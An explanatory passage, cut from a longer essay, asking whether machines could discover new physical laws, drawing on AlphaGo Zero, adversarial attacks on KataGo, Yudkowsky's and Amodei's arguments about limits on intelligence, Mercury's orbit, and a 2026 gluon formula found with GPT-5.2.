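Balani and Panda's own example is Max Planck, who proposed in 1900 that matter exchanges energy with radiation in units of *h*ν. Classical physics implied that a hot body should radiate infinite energy at high frequencies. On their account, Planck gave up a classical assumption because he could not accept this result, and bodily experience played no part. They conclude that a machine needs its errors to have physical consequences that grow with the size of the error, but a language model uses the same energy whether its answer is right or wrong.

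Their account of the history is doubtful. Planck already had a formula that fitted the measured spectrum, as they acknowledge, and he introduced the energy units while looking for a way to derive it. Paul Ehrenfest coined the phrase "ultraviolet catastrophe" for the infinite result only in 1911. Planck therefore relied more on induction than they allow, but his case still supports their claim that a new premise need not come from a bodily simulation.

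The proposed energy cost has less support. Balani and Panda cite tests in which a model with 70 billion weights correctly answered every question about known results, but only 17 percent of questions that required reasoning about unfamiliar physical situations. The model's uncertainty about its next word was almost the same in both cases. This is evidence that the model did not detect when it lacked the knowledge to answer, but it does not show that the remedy has to involve energy, since a program could also check its predictions and revise a rule that fails. Balani and Panda have not run the experiments they propose to test their idea.

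Shalyt and colleagues agree that induction and deduction are not enough, but they think choosing the problem is the harder part. A large search can produce many new ideas, but a physicist has to judge which are worth years of work, and people rarely write down how they make that judgement. Language models also learn to give answers that look sensible to most experts, whereas Einstein worked for years on a problem that few of his colleagues considered urgent. Asking a model trained only on text up to 1911 for a new theory of gravity would already choose the problem for it.

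## Go learned from scratch, and what physics lacks

Unlike a language model, which starts from what people have written, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero (2017) started with only the rules of the board game Go. Within days it outplayed the program that had beaten one of the world's best players, which makes it a clear case of a machine doing without accumulated human knowledge. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19 × 19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. A player captures a group of an opponent's connected stones by occupying every empty point next to it.

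### How AlphaGo Zero learned

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a neural network with two outputs. For any position, it gives a probability for each possible move and an estimate *v* of the result, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. The network started with random weights, so its first outputs were useless. It improved by repeating four steps:

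1. Before each move, the program simulated 1,600 lines of play from the current position.
2. It played a move that these simulations had explored often.
3. At the end of the game, the rules determined the winner, which the program recorded as *z* = 1 or −1.
4. Training brought the network's move probabilities closer to the outcome of the search, and *v* closer to *z*.

At each point in a simulation, the program followed the move with the highest value of

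*Q* + *cP*√*N*total / (1 + *N*)

Here *Q* is the network's average estimate of the result after this move, *P* is the probability the network gives the move, *N* is the number of times the search has tried it, *N*total is the number of tries for all moves in that position, and *c* is a constant. The second term shrinks as a move gets more tries, so the search begins with moves that have a high *P* and gradually concentrates on those with a high *Q*.

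Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 80 percent and move B 20 percent, but the search tries A 400 times and B 1,200 times. Training then pushes the probabilities towards 25 percent for A and 75 percent for B. The next search starts from better guesses, so it produces stronger play with the same number of simulations.

The program played 4.9 million games against itself in about three days. After 36 hours it was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and after 72 hours it beat that version 100 games to 0. A larger network, trained for 40 days on 29 million games, beat AlphaGo Master 89 to 11. AlphaGo Master had started from human games and had beaten top professionals 60 to 0 online.

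Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to imitate human experts. It predicted the experts' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered standard corner sequences and later favored some that professionals did not know. It mastered ladders, long capturing sequences that human players learn early, only late in training.

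AlphaGo Zero learned Go in days because it could produce about 19 games every second. It needed 4.9 million games, which would take two people about 560 years of nonstop play at an hour per game. AlphaGo Zero is therefore no evidence for Yudkowsky's claim about the falling apple, that an ideal reasoner needs very few observations.

### Yudkowsky's argument about human knowledge

In 2017, Yudkowsky drew a different lesson from the program in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded. He applied the lesson to his long dispute with the economist Robin Hanson over how suddenly AI might improve. As Yudkowsky recalls it, Hanson expected progress to depend on knowledge that many people and companies build up piece by piece. AlphaGo Zero used none of the knowledge about Go that people had built up over centuries, and it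 played better without it. In a later list of the dangers of advanced AI, also published by MIRI, Yudkowsky generalises that such systems "will not be upper-bounded by human ability or human learning speed".

He concedes that Go is a closed system that allows self-play. But people had the same system and still took centuries to learn what the program learned in days. Everything a player needs to know follows from the rules, so a lack of evidence cannot explain the delay. This is a good argument against treating the human pace as a natural limit.

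Yudkowsky then says that anyone who still expects slow progress must assume the world contains many facts that are hard to learn however fast a machine thinks. He doubts this and wants people to look for evidence against it. There is some evidence for it in physics, such as Kepler's long waits between oppositions of Mars. Hanson replied that computing has produced many simple, general tools, and that one more doesn't show that a few are enough for everything.

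### The encirclement that beats KataGo

Even a superhuman Go program can have large gaps. KataGo, which also learned by self-play, was the strongest publicly available Go program when researchers attacked it. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program solely to beat it. This attacker played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

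Wang and colleagues' first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules KataGo had trained on. After they blocked this trick, a new attacker found a better one. The new attacker lets KataGo form a ring around some of the attacker's stones, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo fails to defend in time and loses the whole ring.

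This attacker won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, and 72 percent when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move. Training it took less than 14 percent of the computation used to train KataGo. Yet it loses to amateurs. Human experts have copied its strategy without a computer's help and consistently beaten several superhuman programs.

KataGo's way of judging whether a group is safe is a shortcut. It works in the positions that arise when strong programs play each other, but fails on rings that such games rarely produce. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested several repairs. KataGo's developer had added hand-made ring positions to its training games, and the resulting network never lost to the original attacker. Tseng and colleagues also alternated between training the attacker and the defender for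 nine rounds. They then trained new attackers against the repaired networks:

| Repair | New attack | Positions KataGo searched per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, network of December 2023 | KataGo gives away two stones and cannot legally recapture | 512 | 91% |
| More such positions, network of May 2024 | A larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A ring around a very small group | 65,536 | 42% |
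| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A long ring, by an attacker that had not taken part in the rounds | 512 | 81% |

Training the long-ring attacker took less than 5 percent of the computation used to train the defender. Replacing KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, a design with a different inductive bias, did not remove the weakness either. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness, because a program that only plays opponents with its own habits may never learn what those habits miss. The repairs made the attacks harder, and later programs may resist them better. But people see the rings in these attacks as much the same and can easily defend against all of them. The networks seem to have learned particular rings without learning what the rings have in common.

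A high average score is also poor evidence for a physical law, because similar gaps may remain. With no attacker looking for them, the gaps are less dangerous than in Go but also easier to miss. Researchers could train a second machine to look for conditions in which a proposed law fails. Unlike in Go, where a computer is enough for such a search, each suspected failure would have to be checked by measurement.

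### What Go supplied

Silver and colleagues report that they gave AlphaGo Zero the exact rules of Go, the grid, and the fact that rotating or reflecting the board does not change the game. The rules mattered most because the program used them in every simulation. In physics, however, the learner is trying to find the rules. A simulator contains only the laws its programmers know and any mistakes they made, like those the evolved robots exploited. Self-play in a Newtonian simulation of the solar system could therefore never reveal the extra turning of Mercury's orbit that Newton's laws don't predict.

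DeepMind's later program MuZero weakens this contrast somewhat, because it looked ahead using a model of Go it had learned instead of the rules. But it still learned from millions of games in which a program enforced the rules and reported the winner, so it had a perfect simulation of Go.

A trial in Go also takes little time and no new equipment. Some experiments in physics are as easy, such as dropping a stone, but those that would test today's theories often require new instruments. Theorists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964, and physicists found it in 2012 with an accelerator 27 kilometres around. Einstein predicted gravitational waves in 1916. To detect one in 2015, physicists had to measure a change of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ metres, roughly a four-hundredth of the width of a proton, in detector arms 4 kilometres long. Better thinking might have produced the designs for these instruments sooner,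 but people would still have had to build them.

Finally, a finished game of Go has a definite winner, but an experiment can give a wrong reading. In 2011, neutrinos appeared to travel from Switzerland to Italy faster than light, mainly because a fibre-optic cable was badly connected. Even when a correct reading contradicts a prediction, it does not show which assumption failed. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier inferred an unseen planet, and observers found Neptune in 1846. He explained an anomaly in Mercury's orbit the same way, but that planet did not exist.

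In *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017), DeepMind hoped that similar techniques would work on other "structured problems", including protein folding. DeepMind later made great progress on protein folding with AlphaFold, but AlphaFold learned from more than 100,000 structures that laboratories had determined over decades. Self-play could not have supplied those structures, because no fast and exact simulator of folding existed.

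### How long Mercury makes an astronomer wait

Mercury's orbit shows how waiting time can limit discovery. Suppose an astronomer looking for the unexplained 43 arcseconds per century can measure the direction of Mercury's perihelion, its closest point to the Sun, to within 5 arcseconds, once at the start and once at the end. The error in the difference is √(5² + 5²), or about 7.1 arcseconds. A convincing detection, at three standard deviations, needs a shift of 21.2 arcseconds. The anomaly grows by 0.43 arcseconds a year, so the wait is

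21.2 / 0.43 ≈ 49 years

The speed of the astronomer's thinking does not enter into this calculation. More measurements or better instruments do help:

| Measurements | Wait |
|---|---|
| One at each end, accurate to 5 arcseconds | 49 years |
| One every year, accurate to 5 arcseconds | 24 years |
| One every year at each of 100 observatories, same accuracy | 5 years |
| One at each end, accurate to 0.5 arcseconds | 5 years |

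With regular measurements, the wait shrinks only with the cube root of their number, so cutting it tenfold takes a thousand times as many measurements. Even this assumes that the measurements' errors are independent. If all the observatories use the same faulty star catalogue, adding more observatories will not remove the error.

Old records can eliminate the wait. Le Verrier announced the anomaly in 1859 using observations of Mercury crossing the face of the Sun between 1697 and 1848. Over those 151 years the anomaly grew to about 65 arcseconds, nine times the error in this example. His figure was 38 arcseconds per century, which may be where titotal's value comes from. Simon Newcomb raised it to 43 in 1882. Le Verrier also had to calculate how much the other planets turn Mercury's orbit. A computer would have greatly shortened that work, and a machine with the same records could have found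 the anomaly almost at once.

### Amodei's limits on intelligence

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, discusses such limits in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He borrows the economists' idea of marginal returns and asks how much additional intelligence achieves when something else is scarce. He names five limiting factors:

- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals take a certain time to grow, and experiments often have to follow one another.
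- **The need for data.** Particle physicists have many ingenious theories, but accelerators do not supply enough data to choose between them. Amodei doubts that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, except perhaps by getting a larger accelerator built sooner.
- **Intrinsic complexity.** Some systems are too chaotic for even a powerful AI to predict much further ahead than people can today.
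- **Constraints from people.** Laws, clinical trials and habits slow down changes.
- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, for example.

Amodei nevertheless predicts a "compressed 21st century", in which AI produces about 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years. He argues that intelligent systems gradually find ways around most of the limits, for instance by inventing a laboratory test that replaces a slow animal experiment. He also thinks some discoveries could have come much earlier. Biologists had known of CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took about 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool.

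His forecast requires roughly a tenfold speed-up, which puts a limit on waiting. If a share *w* of a project's time goes on waiting and a machine does the rest *s* times faster, the whole project speeds up by

1 / (*w* + (1 − *w*)/*s*)

If half the time is waiting, even a machine that thinks a hundred times faster only doubles the pace. To reach a tenfold speed-up, waiting must take up less than a tenth of the original time, or the machine must also shorten the waits. That may be possible in biology, where many experiments are short and can run side by side. It looks much harder in fundamental physics, which relies on a few very large instruments. Amodei's accelerator example supports this.

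### The argument from chaos

Amodei mentions chaos only briefly, but Heninger and Johnson (2023) make it their main argument in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, written for AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI. They point out that small errors in a chaotic system grow exponentially, so better measurement extends a forecast only logarithmically. If errors double every two days, halving the starting error extends the useful forecast by two days, and reducing it a millionfold extends the forecast by about 40 days.

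Weather forecasts, for instance, are useful for about ten days, according to Heninger and Johnson, after which past climate is a better guide. Since very small errors grow fastest, extremely precise measurements would gain even less time than in the example. Quantum uncertainty also prevents anyone from reducing the starting error to zero. A superintelligence could still predict some averages and patterns, as people already do, but not the details that chaos makes unpredictable.

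In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala accepts that such limits exist but sees no reason to think that people are already close to them. He also draws on research showing that people need repeated tasks and prompt feedback to become real experts. Weather forecasters and chess players get both, but clinical psychologists mostly do not. On this view, getting a definite result from every game of Go matters as much as the number of games played.

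Chaos hinders the prediction of events much more than the discovery of laws. A simple law can produce chaotic motion, and Schmidt and Lipson's program recovered the energy formula of a double pendulum from such motion. Measurements over short intervals are enough to find that formula, so nobody has to forecast the pendulum's position a minute ahead. Chaos makes it harder to test a law by its long-range predictions, but a researcher can usually test predictions over a shorter time.

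### Better experiments, robots and archives

Choosing a better object to measure may be the most helpful of three ways to shorten the wait for evidence. In 1974, Russell Hulse and Joseph Taylor discovered two very dense stars orbiting each other every eight hours, one of which sends out regular radio pulses. Their orbit turns by 4.2 degrees a year, which Mercury's anomaly would take 35,000 years to match. A machine might think of looking for such a system long before a person would, but finding this one required a radio telescope, which nobody had in Le Verrier's time.

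Automated laboratories can run many experiments at once and work through the night. In 2023, researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported that their A-Lab had made 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days. A group including the chemists Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop re-examined the data in 2024 and argued that none of the materials was new. In their view, the automatic analysis of X-ray patterns had misidentified known compounds as new. The robots had sped up the experiments, but identifying the products was still a bottleneck. Automation also cannot speed up observations that depend on natural motion, such as Mercury's orbit.

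Archives may hold evidence that nobody has recognised. The first known fast radio burst, a flash of radio waves from far outside our galaxy, reached an Australian telescope in 2001, but astronomers didn't find it in the recordings until 2007. A machine that reread every such archive could make discoveries without waiting for new data. But nobody knows how many discoveries remain, and an archive contains only what people chose to record. Archives are also passive data, with the same weakness as the webcam video.

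### A gluon formula that needed no experiment

Some problems in physics require no new data because the theory is already known. In February 2026, OpenAI and physicists from several universities published a new formula for gluons, the particles that carry the force between quarks. Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, describes the work in *LLMs Conjecture, Prove, and Challenge* (2026).

The formula concerns scattering amplitudes, numbers that physicists use to calculate the probability of each outcome of a collision. Physicists had long assumed that, in the simplest approximation, the amplitude is zero when one gluon spins in the opposite sense to all the others. The new work shows that it is not zero when the gluons' momenta have a special alignment called the half-collinear limit. This alignment requires complex-valued momenta or a space-time with two dimensions of time, so no collider can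 test the formula directly.

People and models divided the work as follows:

| Step | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Identify the special case as worth studying, building on earlier work by Edward Witten and others | Physicists |
| Calculate the amplitudes for small numbers of gluons by hand | Physicists |
| Simplify these results and guess a formula for any number of gluons | GPT-5.2 Pro |
| Derive the same formula separately and prove it, in about 12 hours | A version of GPT-5.2 with additional software |
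| Check the formula against known requirements | Physicists |

The simplification was a real contribution, because the physicists had not found the short formula themselves and the hand-calculated expressions grow extremely fast as the number of gluons increases. The standard method needs 220 diagrams for a process involving six gluons and more than 10 million for one involving ten.

They checked the formula against the Berends–Giele recursion and the soft theorem. The recursion builds the amplitude for many gluons from those for fewer, so the formula has to agree with it at every step. The soft theorem specifies how an amplitude must behave as one gluon's energy approaches zero. Both checks are far stricter than fitting a formula to a few cases, which would leave the same problem as the two rules for the falling stone.

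The problem had nearly everything that Go supplied. The theory of gluons provided exact rules, small cases could be worked out by calculation alone, and a proof could settle whether the formula was right. The result is therefore good evidence that a model can quickly find an unknown consequence of a known law, but weaker evidence that it could find a new law. Physicists have found such formulas the same way. In 1986, Stephen Parke and Tomasz Taylor guessed a short formula for a related set of gluon amplitudes, and others later proved it. Anthropic likewise distinguishes GPT-5.2's pattern recognition from the conceptual step of knowing where to look.

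Outsiders can find it hard to judge how much a prompt contributes. OpenAI claimed that an internal model correctly answered six of the ten problems in First Proof, a set of unpublished research problems in mathematics, but at least one prompt had suggested a specific method of proof. The mathematicians who set the problems also note that most research consists of working out what the question is.

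The gluon researchers report that the same approach has also produced amplitudes for gravitons, but this work again starts from a theory of gravity that people had already written down. No such calculation can settle whether that theory describes nature at the smallest distances.
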